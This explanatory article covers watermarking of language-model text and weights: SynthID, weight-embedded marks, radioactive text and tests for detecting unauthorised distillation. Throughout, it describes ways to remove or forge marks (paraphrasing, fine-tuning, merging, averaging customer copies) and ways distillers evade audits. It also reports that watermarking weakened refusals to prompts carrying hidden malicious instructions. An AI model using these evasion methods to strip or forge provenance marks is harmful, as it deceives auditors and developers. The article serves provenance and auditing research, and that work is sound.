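*Vaporizer* (2026) tried several ways of altering SynthID text. The most effective, an automatic paraphraser, succeeded on only 14% of samples by the paper's measure, but it probably made many more undetectable. The paper counted a success only when the average of the 0s and 1s fell below one half. Completely unmarked text would meet that condition only about half the time, and a detector needs an average well above one half before it can report a match.

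An attacker who targets the detector may do better. Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, prove that SynthID's average score becomes vulnerable as the number of tournament rounds increases, and report an attack that completely defeats it without access to the model's internals. Claims of easy removal still need checking. After Anthropic's announcement, more than 10,000 people on GitHub starred a tool that its maker said would strip Claude's watermark, but Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked.

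### The impossibility argument

In 2023 Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can withstand every attacker. Their argument assumes that an attacker can judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt, and can make small random changes that often keep it good. It also assumes that a long series of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

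If so, an attacker who keeps making changes and rejects the bad ones will eventually have something close to a random good answer. Most good answers to a prompt must count as unmarked, or the detector would constantly flag innocent writers, so the altered text will probably have lost its mark. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme, and the model that makes the changes can be weaker than the one that wrote the text.

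How much this matters in practice depends on how well the assumptions hold. *Sandcastles in the Storm*, a later reply, reported experiments in which they held poorly, because the altered texts kept traces of their origin for a long time and automatic judges often misjudged quality. In a long technical document, altering one claim can make another wrong, so small changes may also fail to lead from one good version to another. But open models get better at judging and rewriting text each year, which makes the assumptions easier to meet.

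The argument applies only to removing watermarks. It gives an auditor another reason not to assume that unmarked text is human-written, but it does not weaken the evidence from a mark that is present.

### Forged marks

A forger would want the opposite result, a text that Claude or Gemini never wrote but that carries its mark. Someone who collects enough marked text can learn part of the pattern without the key. In ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, forgeries succeeded 15% of the time after 90,000 queries to the marked model. SynthID's trained detector reduced this to 5%. Forgery is therefore expensive and unreliable, but a 5% success rate is still far above the error rates in the worked example, because the p-value applies only to text that nobody designed to pass the test.

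Forgery is a more serious problem when the mark identifies a specific party. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) describes how an attacker without the key can make a multi-bit mark identify a party the attacker chooses. If each of A's customers had a separate message, one customer could try to frame another. An auditor should look for other evidence, such as server logs, before acting on a match.

If a watermark survives editing, someone can change a few words of a genuine marked answer so that it gives dangerous advice and leave the mark largely intact. Research presented on AIhub describes this kind of conflict between surviving edits and resisting misuse as a fundamental trade-off among common designs.

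A watermark can be designed so that anyone can check for it but only the key's owner can create it, as with digital signatures. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, a thesis, constructs such a watermark for language models. These watermarks may be fragile. *Vaporizer* found that a publicly detectable scheme lost its mark under small edits faster than SynthID did.

### Effects on refusals and tools

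A distortion-free watermark preserves the model's probabilities only on average over all possible keys, but a real service may use the same key for months. Suppose a model would refuse a particular harmful request 90% of the time. Under Gumbel-max, each key fixes the answer to that request, so with one key in ten the model would give a harmful answer every time. SynthID keeps some randomness, so the effect should be weaker, but the same reasoning applies.

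Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published in September 2026, found such effects in practice. The company ran six models with and without SynthID, using the configuration that should not distort individual answers. The watermark changed how often models called software tools correctly and weakened some refusals when the prompt contained hidden malicious instructions. The effect depended on the model and the key. On some models, adding the watermark changed the answers more than altering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness.

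Lasso sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in finding such problems. Its results are consistent with Anthropic's tests, which looked at content, creativity and readability. Average scores can also hide the effect, because a key that weakens some refusals may strengthen others. Developers could test refusals with the exact key they plan to use.

*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) reports a related problem, in which watermarked answers departed from evidence in the prompt that the unmarked model had used correctly. The test started from questions the unmarked model got right, so some second attempts would probably fail by chance even without a watermark. The fair comparison is with a rerun of the unmarked model under a new seed, as in the prose tests by Nemecek and colleagues.

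### Running the weights without the sampler

All of these schemes act after the model has computed its probabilities. Raschka notes that a developer can therefore add one to an existing model without retraining it. For the same reason, the weight files contain no trace of the watermark. Anyone who has them can generate unwatermarked text with ordinary sampling software, even without knowing that the developer used a watermark.

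If A's developer marks everything its own service writes, an exact copy on someone else's server still produces unmarked text, even though its hash matches the original. So do the quantized version, the law firm's fine-tuned version and the merge, unless their operators add a mark. Even then, the operators would normally use their own keys, so the developer's detector would find nothing. Watermarking software is easy to get, since the serving program vLLM has a documented text-watermarking feature (cited in *SOLO*, 2026), but an operator who wants to avoid recognition can leave it off.

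The student is a partial exception, because a model trained on a large amount of A's marked text can pick up a faint trace of the pattern. To identify descendants, the developer would need a mark carried in the weights themselves.

A thief who steals the weights from the developer's servers might also find the watermark key there, because the software that serves the model needs it. The thief could then put A's mark on text from any other model. Storing the key in separate protected hardware would make this harder, but the thief could still run the stolen weights without a mark.

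## Watermarks built into the weights

Anyone who runs a copy of A can leave out the watermarking software, but they still need the weights. If A's developer builds a mark into the weights, every exact copy carries it, and the quantized, fine-tuned and merged versions may too.

Developers can build a watermark into a model's weights in two ways. They can write a message into the weights, and an auditor then needs the suspect's files to read it. Or they can change the weights so that the model produces watermarked text even with ordinary sampling software, and the auditor then needs only the text.

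### Writing a message into the weights

Researchers first wrote a message into a network's weights in 2017. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) explains how the method works. The developer averages some of the weights to get a list of k numbers, w. The developer also draws a secret key, a table with k rows and one column for each bit of the message. To read a bit, the auditor multiplies each number in w by the matching entry in that bit's column and adds up the products. A positive sum means 1 and a negative sum means 0.

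Suppose w is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and the first column is (1, 2, −1). The sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, so the bit is 0. If the developer wants a 1, training has to move the weights until the sum is positive. It does this by minimising:

total loss = loss on the main task + λ × penalty for wrong bits

A larger λ makes training favour the correct message more strongly. Networks have so many weights that training can usually keep the penalty low with almost no loss of accuracy.

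This method is weak because a forger can adjust the key without changing the weights. In the example, changing the column to (−1, −2, 1) turns the bit into a 1. A forger can therefore find a key that extracts any chosen message from someone else's model. When Yao and colleagues tried this, their forged keys recovered every bit of the false message.

NeuralMark prevents forgers from adjusting a key to fit a message by making the message a 256-bit hash of the key. Changing the key to fix one bit also changes about half of the message. A forger can then only try random keys, each of which gets about half the bits right. NeuralMark requires at least 226 of the 256 bits (88.28%) to match, which a random key would achieve about once in 10^38 attempts.

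The message also determines which weights carry it. The software lines the message up with the list of weights, repeating it as often as necessary, and keeps only the weights that fall next to a 1. Four rounds of this leave about a sixteenth of the weights. A rival's key would select a different sixteenth, so a second mark would disturb few of the weights that carry the first. In one test on an image classifier, the attackers embedded a second mark with λ set 1,000 times as high as the original's. All of NeuralMark's bits survived, while only 54% of the 2017 method's bits were still correct, which is close to guessing.

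Fine-tuning didn't change any of NeuralMark's bits either, and random pruning left nearly all of them intact. But these attacks were on image classifiers. Yao and colleagues also marked two sizes of GPT-2, mainly to check that the models still produced good text. The attack results may not hold for a model the size of A. The attackers they consider also have limited computing power and don't try shuffling the hidden units. The developer would have to undo that shuffling before reading the mark.

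An auditor who has both sets of weights can test whether one model descends from the other without a watermark. A watermark adds support for a claim of ownership, because only the developer should have the key, and it can carry information, such as the name of the customer who received the copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a similar mark in one layer of a language model and reports signs that it survives fine-tuning.

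Some watermarks are designed to break when a model is modified. *DeepiSign-G* (Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) hides a record of a model's training in its weights so that changing the weights corrupts the record. This combines some of the functions of a hash and a lineage record, but it can't help an auditor find modified descendants.

### Training a model to watermark its own text

If the suspect model is behind an API, or the auditor has only a document, the mark has to show up in the text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, describe the most common approach, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer trains a model to imitate its own watermarked output:

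1. Make two copies of the model. One is the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, and the other is the student.
2. Run the same ordinary text through both. At each position, adjust the teacher's probabilities for the next token with a normal watermark, such as the green-list bonus.
3. Train the student to give the adjusted probabilities by itself.

In the earlier green-list example, a well-trained student would give the green token a probability of about 88% without a bonus or special software. The developer can then use the ordinary green-list detector on the student's text. In a simpler version, the student trains on the watermarked teacher's text without access to the teacher's probabilities.

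In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama 3.1 8B this way in about four hours on four GPUs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector detected the watermark in 98.7% of the student's English texts. Marking lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.8% to 67.5%, and its score on school maths problems from 85.0% to 82.5%.

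### GaussMark

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) marks a model without training it, by adding a small random number to every weight in a single matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, that matrix has about 58 million of the model's 8 billion weights. The random numbers are the secret key. They make the model slightly more likely to write some texts and slightly less likely to write others.

The detector runs the text through the developer's original model and calculates a gradient, g. For each of the 58 million weights, g gives how fast the text's log-probability would rise if that weight increased. The detector then computes:

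score = (ξ · g) / (σ × ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the noise, σ is its standard deviation and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if a model had only two weights, with ξ = (0.05, 0.12), σ = 0.1 and gradient g = (3, 4), the score would be (0.15 + 0.48) / (0.1 × 5) = 1.26.

If the text has no connection to the key, the score follows the standard normal distribution exactly, whether a person or another model wrote it. A score of 1.26 has a p-value of 0.10, and a score of 3.1 has a p-value of 0.001. The auditor doesn't need the suspect's weights or, in practice, the prompt. Checking 1,000 tokens takes less than a second.

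Block and colleagues chose the matrix and the amount of noise separately for each model, so that quality hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B's score on school maths fell from 63.0% to 61.1%, while two other models' scores rose slightly. All three changes could be due to chance.

How well GaussMark works seems to depend heavily on these choices. At a 1% false-positive rate, Scharff and colleagues detected 89% of texts from a marked Llama 3.1 8B. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reported a detection rate of only about 40% for one model on one kind of text. Developers should therefore measure the detection rate on their own model before releasing it.

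### What the marks survive

Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama 2 7B with several methods, modified each marked model in the ways that users commonly do, and had it write 100 texts of 200 tokens. These are the shares they detected at a 5% false-positive rate:

| Change to the marked model | Trained-in green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
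| Half the weights pruned | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merged, 10% unmarked original | 98% | 97% |
| Merged, 50% unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merged, 90% unmarked original | 4% | 10% |
| Adapter trained on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% |
| All weights fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| All weights fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| All weights fine-tuned on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

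Quantization and pruning do little damage to the watermark because they are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Merging dilutes it. Fine-tuning is the worst of the four because ordinary text doesn't favour the watermark's green tokens, so a model trained on it gradually unlearns the preference. The people in these scenarios aren't trying to remove the watermark, but a thief could do so by fine-tuning the model on freely available web text.

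An older scheme called Unremovable survived merging better, but it adds a component that popular architectures don't have, and users can remove the mark by disabling that component.

The mark also fades fastest in the kind of text used for fine-tuning. After Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned their marked model on German text, the detector caught the mark in 35% of the model's English texts but only 14% of its German ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. An auditor investigating the law firm's model should therefore ask it to write about something other than contracts.

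These detection rates are for single short texts, but an auditor with access to a service can collect many. A detection rate of 29% at the 5% cut-off corresponds to an average GaussMark score of about 1.1. If the score grows with the square root of the text's length, as it does for sampling-time watermarks, testing ten such answers together would give an average score of about 3.5, with a p-value of about 0.0003. An auditor could therefore identify the model behind a service even if the mark is too faint to identify the source of a single document.

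More training on watermarked text makes the watermark last longer. When Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked a small GPT-2 model using 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million, the detection rate after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text was 84%, compared with 73%. Doing the same for a much larger model would be expensive.

### Newer methods

Scharff and colleagues wanted the watermark to survive merging, because people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. At every training step, their software blends the student with the unmarked original in a random proportion, then adjusts the student so that the blend produces the watermark. When they merged the marked model half and half with the original, detection of a trained-in Gumbel-max watermark rose from about 7% with ordinary training to about 88% with their method.

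They also tried a more realistic case, in which a user fine-tunes the marked model once on maths and once on German, then merges the two versions equally. The detection rates are again at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Text | Ordinary training | Training with simulated merges |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 47% |
| German | 22% | 70% |
| Maths | 8% | 53% |

With the new training, the merged model was easier to detect than either of the fine-tuned models it came from, probably because the two rounds of fine-tuning had damaged the mark in different ways and averaging reduced both kinds of damage. But the method hardly helps against fine-tuning alone. After German fine-tuning, the detector found 34% of the English texts with the new training and 35% with ordinary training. The threat model is a user who merges models for their own purposes, so the results don't show how well the mark would survive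 deliberate attempts to remove it.

OpenStamp was designed to withstand fine-tuning and paraphrasing. It has a fixed set of green lists, and Bakshi and colleagues build the rules for choosing between them into the model's last layer, which turns its internal values into scores for tokens. Passages with similar meanings lead to similar lists, so a paraphrase should keep part of the mark. The detector compares how probable the text is under the marked model and the original:

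score = average over all tokens of log(probability under the marked model / probability under the original)

Bakshi and colleagues report detecting at least 99% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and say that OpenStamp is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier marks. The developer has to keep the original last layer secret, because anyone who had it could work out the mark by subtraction. This rules out using OpenStamp on models whose original weights are already public. OpenStamp's score has no generally valid p-value, because the typical score for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

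Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested OpenStamp on two models in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, using texts of only 64 tokens. After 8-bit quantization or 30% pruning, the detector still found 86% to 95% of the texts. After 500 steps of training an adapter on web text, it found 29% for one model and 12% for the other. OpenStamp may well last longer than earlier watermarks, but such brief fine-tuning is enough to hide it in most short texts.

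The detector flagged none of the 500 unmarked texts per model, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. All of these texts came from the original models, so an auditor would also need to know how often the detector flags human writing.

Shekhar and colleagues also derive a formula that helps explain why fine-tuning does so much more damage than quantization:

change in average evidence per token ≈ Cov(d, r)

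For each possible next token, d is the amount the mark adds to its score and r is the amount the later modification adds. The covariance is negative if the modification tends to lower the scores of tokens that the mark raises. Training on unmarked text tends to do this, whereas rounding errors should be largely uncorrelated with the mark. The formula closely predicted the average loss of evidence after fine-tuning in both models.

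*SAME* (2026) reports a mark that persisted through repeated fine-tuning on different tasks. But the mark relies on a private vocabulary, so it is closer to the planted answers described earlier than to a watermark on ordinary text.

### Strength, quality and persistence

Developers can make any of these marks stronger, but doing so makes the text worse. Scharff and colleagues measured this tradeoff by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama with different green-list bonuses. Perplexity measures how badly another model predicts the text, so a higher number usually means less natural writing.

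| Bonus | Detected before merging | Perplexity | Detected after an equal merge with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55% | 4.98 | 12% |
| 2.0 | 96% | 6.25 | 60% |
| 2.3 | 98% | 6.69 | 77% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 7.11 | 89% |
| 2.7 | 99% | 7.82 | 90% |

Raising the bonus from 2.0 to 2.5 increases detection after merging from 60% to 89%. A developer who tested only the unmodified model would probably stop at 2.0, because going higher barely improves detection there. Raising the bonus further to 2.7 makes the text noticeably worse for almost no benefit. Scharff and colleagues chose 2.3 for their main experiments.

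Block and colleagues found that increasing GaussMark's noise beyond a certain amount worsens detection as well as quality. They suspect this is because the test relies on the noise being small enough that its effect on the text is roughly proportional to its size.

### A different mark for each recipient

Gloaguen and colleagues note that developers generally release a single fixed version of an open model. A developer that gives its weights to a few customers under contract could instead mark each copy differently to trace leaks. The file hash would identify an unaltered copy, so the mark is needed only if someone has quantized or otherwise changed the files.

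With GaussMark, the developer would draw separate noise for each customer. With NeuralMark, the developer could include a customer's identifier in the data hashed to make the message, although Yao and colleagues left this out of their experiments.

Customers who suspect a mark can compare their copies. If the copies differ in only one matrix, the comparison shows where the mark is, and the customers can average the copies to weaken it. Nasery and colleagues tested how well planted answers withstand this kind of cooperation. For output watermarks, the closest evidence comes from merging a marked model with an unmarked one.

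Averaging two customers' copies halves each customer's noise, which should roughly halve the average score. In Scharff and colleagues' tests, GaussMark's 89% detection rate corresponds to an average score of about 3.6. Halving that score should lower the detection rate to 29% at the same cut-off. They measured about 34% after an equal merge with the unmarked original.

The problem gets worse with many customers, because more keys require a stricter cut-off. At the cut-off of 0.00001 used earlier for 1,000 keys, one text from a single customer's copy would have about a 24% chance of identifying that customer. If two customers had averaged their copies, the chance for each would be less than 1%. The developer could compensate with more text, but the amount needed grows with the square of the number of copies averaged, so two copies would require four times as much text and ten would require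 100 times as much.

A developer who obtains the leaked weights can run a far stronger test by subtracting the original weights and comparing the difference with each customer's noise, using the same formula with the difference in place of g. Over 58 million weights, an otherwise unaltered copy would score about 7,600. If 100 customers had averaged their copies, each of them would still score about 760. Averaging therefore offers almost no protection against a white-box check, although the customers could still retrain the matrix or shuffle its units.

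Customers who average their copies also can't shift the blame onto an innocent customer, because they don't know that customer's noise. However, the developer has every key and can recreate every copy, so a match shows whose copy leaked but doesn't rule out that it leaked from the developer's own servers.

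## What remains of a model after distillation

A mark built into the weights can only identify models made from those weights, and distillation doesn't copy weights. The student in the earlier example learned from A's answers but started from unrelated weights, so its files can't match A's hashes, and it scores like any unrelated model on tests of descent. It is also unlikely to learn the planted answers, because the people collecting its training data don't know the secret prompts that trigger them.

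The student inherits some of A's behaviour, but similar behaviour is weak evidence by itself, since two developers can train similar models on similar text. The evidence is much stronger if A's service watermarks its answers. A student that learns from enough watermarked text picks up part of the watermark's pattern. Because that pattern depends on a secret key, an unrelated model is unlikely to show it.

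### The campaigns that developers reported

Developers routinely distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) gave the example of Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models. The disputes of 2026 concern companies accused of distilling a competitor's model in breach of that competitor's terms of use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed accusation from a developer. It accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look strange for a busy programmer. Resellers made the traffic even harder to spot. One ran more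 than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

OpenAI and Google reported attacks in the same month, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini.

Anthropic attributed the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also used the report to argue for export controls on chips, which gives it an interest in how readers interpret the findings.

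All of this evidence concerns the collection of answers. If Anthropic is right, it shows who sent the prompts, but only a test of the finished models could show which ones those companies trained on the replies.

In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, and listed the models each company used. Moonshot, for example, had allegedly trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

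The agencies' lists are specific but contain some oddities. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of the 12 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after that period and eight months after the first version of R1. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have meant a later version. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Some details, including MiniMax's 24-hour switch, also appear in Anthropic's report, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

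The U.S. agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference, without direct evidence that the state directed anything. SecureWorld's account of the full advisory also mentions no test of a student model.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

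The agencies' three immediate recommendations are to look for suspicious traffic, subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, and share information between companies. Watermarking isn't one of them, and SecureWorld doesn't mention it among the other measures. The altered answers might contain shallower reasoning, and the provider wouldn't tell the customer. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

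### Radioactive text

Researchers call watermarked text radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it. The term comes from 2020 work on images. Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024).

Suppose A's service uses a green-list watermark, and "overcast" is on the green list after the word "looked". A's marked answers will then contain "looked overcast" more often than ordinary English does. A student trained on them learns thousands of slight preferences like this, for certain words after others, as if they were normal facts about the language. It doesn't learn the key or the rule behind the lists.

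If the auditor has the student's weights, the 2024 test works like this:

1. Run text through the student and record which token it ranks highest at each position.
2. Use the secret key to check whether that token is green, given the tokens before it.
3. Count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once.
4. Compare the number of green tokens with the number expected from an unrelated model.

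Even a small excess of green tokens can be detected. If half the vocabulary is green, an unrelated model should choose about 50,000 green tokens at 100,000 different positions, with a standard deviation of 158. A student that chooses 50,800 is about five standard deviations above that, which gives a p-value of about 2 in 10 million. The 2024 paper reported p-values below 0.00001 for tests with access to the student's weights, even when only 5% of its training text carried the watermark.

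An auditor who can only query the student has to count green tokens in the text it writes. This is much harder, partly because the student learned separate preferences for separate contexts. If the watermark depends on one preceding token, common contexts such as "the" will have appeared many times in training, but if it depends on three, most exact sequences will have appeared rarely or never. The student has learned no preference for a new sequence, and it can't compute the green list without the key. The black-box version therefore scores only positions whose preceding tokens also occur in a separate collection of the teacher's watermarked answers.

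Low-temperature sampling makes the trace even fainter because the teacher chooses its most likely token more often, which leaves the watermark fewer choices to influence. The distiller may be able to lower the temperature when requesting answers, even without knowing that a watermark exists.

Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal, the Meta watermark described earlier, is radioactive too. They distilled a student from marked reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, and detected the mark in the student. In a later Meta paper, the older test often failed on the same watermark under harder conditions, where the auditor sees only the student's text.

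### Watermark basins

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) compares the older test with the new one. Sander and Fernandez, who invented the older test, co-wrote the paper.

The researchers first examined the weights of student models. They trained two copies of one base model in the same way, on answers to the same prompts from the same teacher, except that one copy's training answers carried a watermark. They then compared how far training had moved each copy's weights, and subtracted the part of the marked copy's movement that pointed in the same direction as the clean copy's.

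Suppose a model has only two weights, and clean training moves them by (10, 0) while marked training moves them by (9, 1). The 9 is in the direction of the clean movement, so it reflects learning the task. Subtracting (9, 0) leaves (0, 1), the watermark direction.

Moving the marked student a short way along the watermark direction destroyed the trace, but the trace was still detectable after a much longer move along the task direction. Chang and colleagues use the term "watermark basin" for the region where the trace remains detectable. Each key has its own basin, which is long in the task direction and narrow in the watermark direction.

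An auditor outside the company can't see the student's weights, so the black-box test, WM-Basin, estimates the direction from text. It uses a probe, which is a small model that has never seen the watermark. Like GaussMark's detector, it computes gradients, which show how the probe's weights would have to change to make an answer more likely. GaussMark needs the developer's original model, but here any suitable small model will do. The main experiments went through these steps:

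1. The auditor chooses a skill that the suspect may have copied, such as mathematics, and trains the probe briefly on about 450 of the teacher's unmarked answers.
2. The teacher answers 512 questions under its real watermark key. It then answers the same questions under 999 decoy keys, which the same random process generates but which the service has never used.
3. The auditor runs every answer through the probe, computes the gradients and averages them for each key. A fixed random projection shortens each gradient to 8,192 numbers.
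4. The suspect answers 1,900 different questions. The auditor averages the gradients for the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million tokens in all.
5. Most of each gradient reflects the subject and ordinary English. The auditor finds the 100 directions in which 43 unmarked public models vary most, and removes those directions from every gradient.
6. The auditor measures the cosine similarity between what is left of the suspect's gradient and what is left of each key's.

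If the suspect learned from A's marked answers, the real key should score higher than the decoys.

### Why the test needs 999 decoys

The similarity scores mean nothing by themselves, because they vary with the suspect, the questions and the probe. So the auditor looks only at where the real key ranks:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1)

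The ranking works like Zhu and colleagues' test, but uses decoy keys instead of shuffled copies of a model. With 99 decoys, the p-value can't go below 0.01. A p-value of 0.001 requires 999 decoys, and the real key has to outscore all of them. If a single decoy scores higher, the p-value rises to 0.002 and the test no longer flags the suspect at the 0.1% cut-off.

This requires the teacher to generate 512,000 answers, which the auditor can reuse for other suspect models. An auditor who wanted a false-positive rate of one in a million, perhaps to screen a whole model hub, would need 999,999 decoys and about 512 million answers.

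The guarantee also depends on the random draw of the real key. An unlucky key might favour words that one family of unrelated models tends to use anyway. The test could then wrongly flag several models in that family, and would probably do so again with new questions. Repeating the audit with the same key is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

### How many students the test finds

Chang and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into 24 kinds of student with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The teacher's answers carried the TextSeal watermark. They trained 50 students of each kind for each watermark setting, or 1,200 per setting. These are the shares detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate:

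| Preceding tokens the watermark uses | WM-Basin | Older black-box test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

As a check, they also trained 50 students on unmarked answers from the same teacher. WM-Basin flagged none of them, so it was responding to the key, not the teacher's general style. Fifty students are too few to confirm a 0.1% false-positive rate by counting, but the ranking argument doesn't depend on that count.

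The new test also worked better at low temperatures. When the distiller collected answers at a temperature of 0.5 and the watermark used one preceding token, WM-Basin detected 99% of one kind of student, compared with 2% for the older test.

Most of the students WM-Basin missed had failed to learn the task. Chang and colleagues conclude that a distiller can avoid detection only by giving up the skill it wanted to copy, but their results include an exception. With three preceding tokens, WM-Basin found 92% of the students built from the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-8B and only 24% of those built from the base version. The two groups scored 90% and 87% on school maths, so the students built from the base version mostly avoided detection while giving up little of the skill.

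The older test still has some use. With one preceding token, it detected 88% of students built from Gemma-2-2B, while WM-Basin detected 7%. These students were poor at maths, but an auditor could still run both tests on the same text, halving the cut-off for each.

WM-Basin can work with different types of watermark because the teacher only needs to write answers under each key. It found 78% of students when the teacher used SynthID with three preceding tokens. Claude and Gemini both use versions of SynthID-Text, but that watermark usually depends on four preceding tokens. Chang and colleagues tested only up to three, and detection fell with each token they added.

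Detection also depended on the teacher. With three preceding tokens and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the test detected every student of Llama 3.1 8B but only 30% of the students of gpt-oss-120B, the largest teacher in the study.

### Asking about the right subject

The auditor has to ask about the skill that the student copied. Chang and colleagues distilled 100 students on competition-style maths problems, then audited them on five sets of questions. With one preceding token and a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected all the students when the questions came from the same collection as the training problems. It detected 74% on another set of difficult maths problems, 14% on simple school maths, 5% on programming and 1% on general chat. The last two rates are roughly what chance would produce.

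In the main experiments, the auditor also had the advantage of using the same system prompt (a set of instructions placed before every question) that the distiller had used to collect the answers. In two otherwise similar tests with three preceding tokens, detection at the 0.1% rate was 88% with the matching prompt and 45% with a different one.

A developer may find this information in its own logs. If Anthropic has identified the accounts behind a campaign, it can see what they asked about and which instructions they sent. An outside auditor with only a suspect model would have to try several subjects, and each extra test raises the chance of a false match.

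### What weakens the trace

Mixing in other training data is probably the simplest way to weaken the watermark. Chang and colleagues used 1,900 training answers each time and varied the share that carried the watermark. With three preceding tokens and a 1% false-positive rate, WM-Basin did no better than chance when 10% or fewer of the answers were marked. It detected more than 90% of students when three-quarters of the answers were marked.

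In that experiment, the other answers were unmarked text from the same teacher. Text from other teachers should dilute the mark too, and the distillers in the US advisory allegedly used many. If DeepSeek had taken equal amounts from each of the 12 models on its list, one model would have supplied about 8% of the data. A developer that used the same key for all its models would have a larger share. But 10% of the data in the experiment was only 190 of 1,900 answers, while 10% of a campaign with millions of exchanges would be hundreds of thousands or more. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the total amount of marked text matters more.

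The size of the update also affects detection. Chang and colleagues trained their students through adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The detection rate rose from 16% with a small adapter to 100% with one 32 times larger. Training for longer made less difference, and 78% of students were detected after a single pass through the data.

After distillation, developers usually train or compress the model further. The next table shows how many students WM-Basin still found afterwards, at a 1% false-positive rate:

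| Later change to the student | One preceding token | Three preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 100% | 99% |
| 10% of weights pruned | 100% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 100% | 93% |
| Further training on multilingual maths | 16% | 4% |
| Further training on general reasoning | 1% | 1% |

Two standard 4-bit methods lowered detection more, to 25% and 79% with three preceding tokens. Chang and colleagues set these results aside because quantization had badly damaged the students, whose maths scores fell from 71% to between 41% and 56%. But 4-bit versions of public models often work well, so a distiller might be able to quantize a student with less damage. The experiment doesn't show how much of the trace would remain in that case.

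Further training on ordinary text is the more serious problem, because it has no downside for the distiller. Both kinds of further training in the table improved the students' maths scores. A company would probably do something similar anyway to make the model more useful, and could remove the visible trace unintentionally.

Chang and colleagues still found the trace in the weights when they applied the 2024 white-box test to the same students. The test detected at least 82% of those trained further on general reasoning and at least 97% of those trained on multilingual maths. They ran the original distillation answers through each student. An outsider wouldn't have those answers, but the teacher's developer might, because its own service generated them. Several of the accused companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, also publish the weights of many of their models. For those models,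 a developer with good logs could run the stronger test without anyone's cooperation.

### Removing the mark on purpose

*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), by Leyi Pan, Aiwei Liu and colleagues, studies distillers who know about the watermark. The simplest of the three methods it describes is to paraphrase the teacher's answers before training on them.

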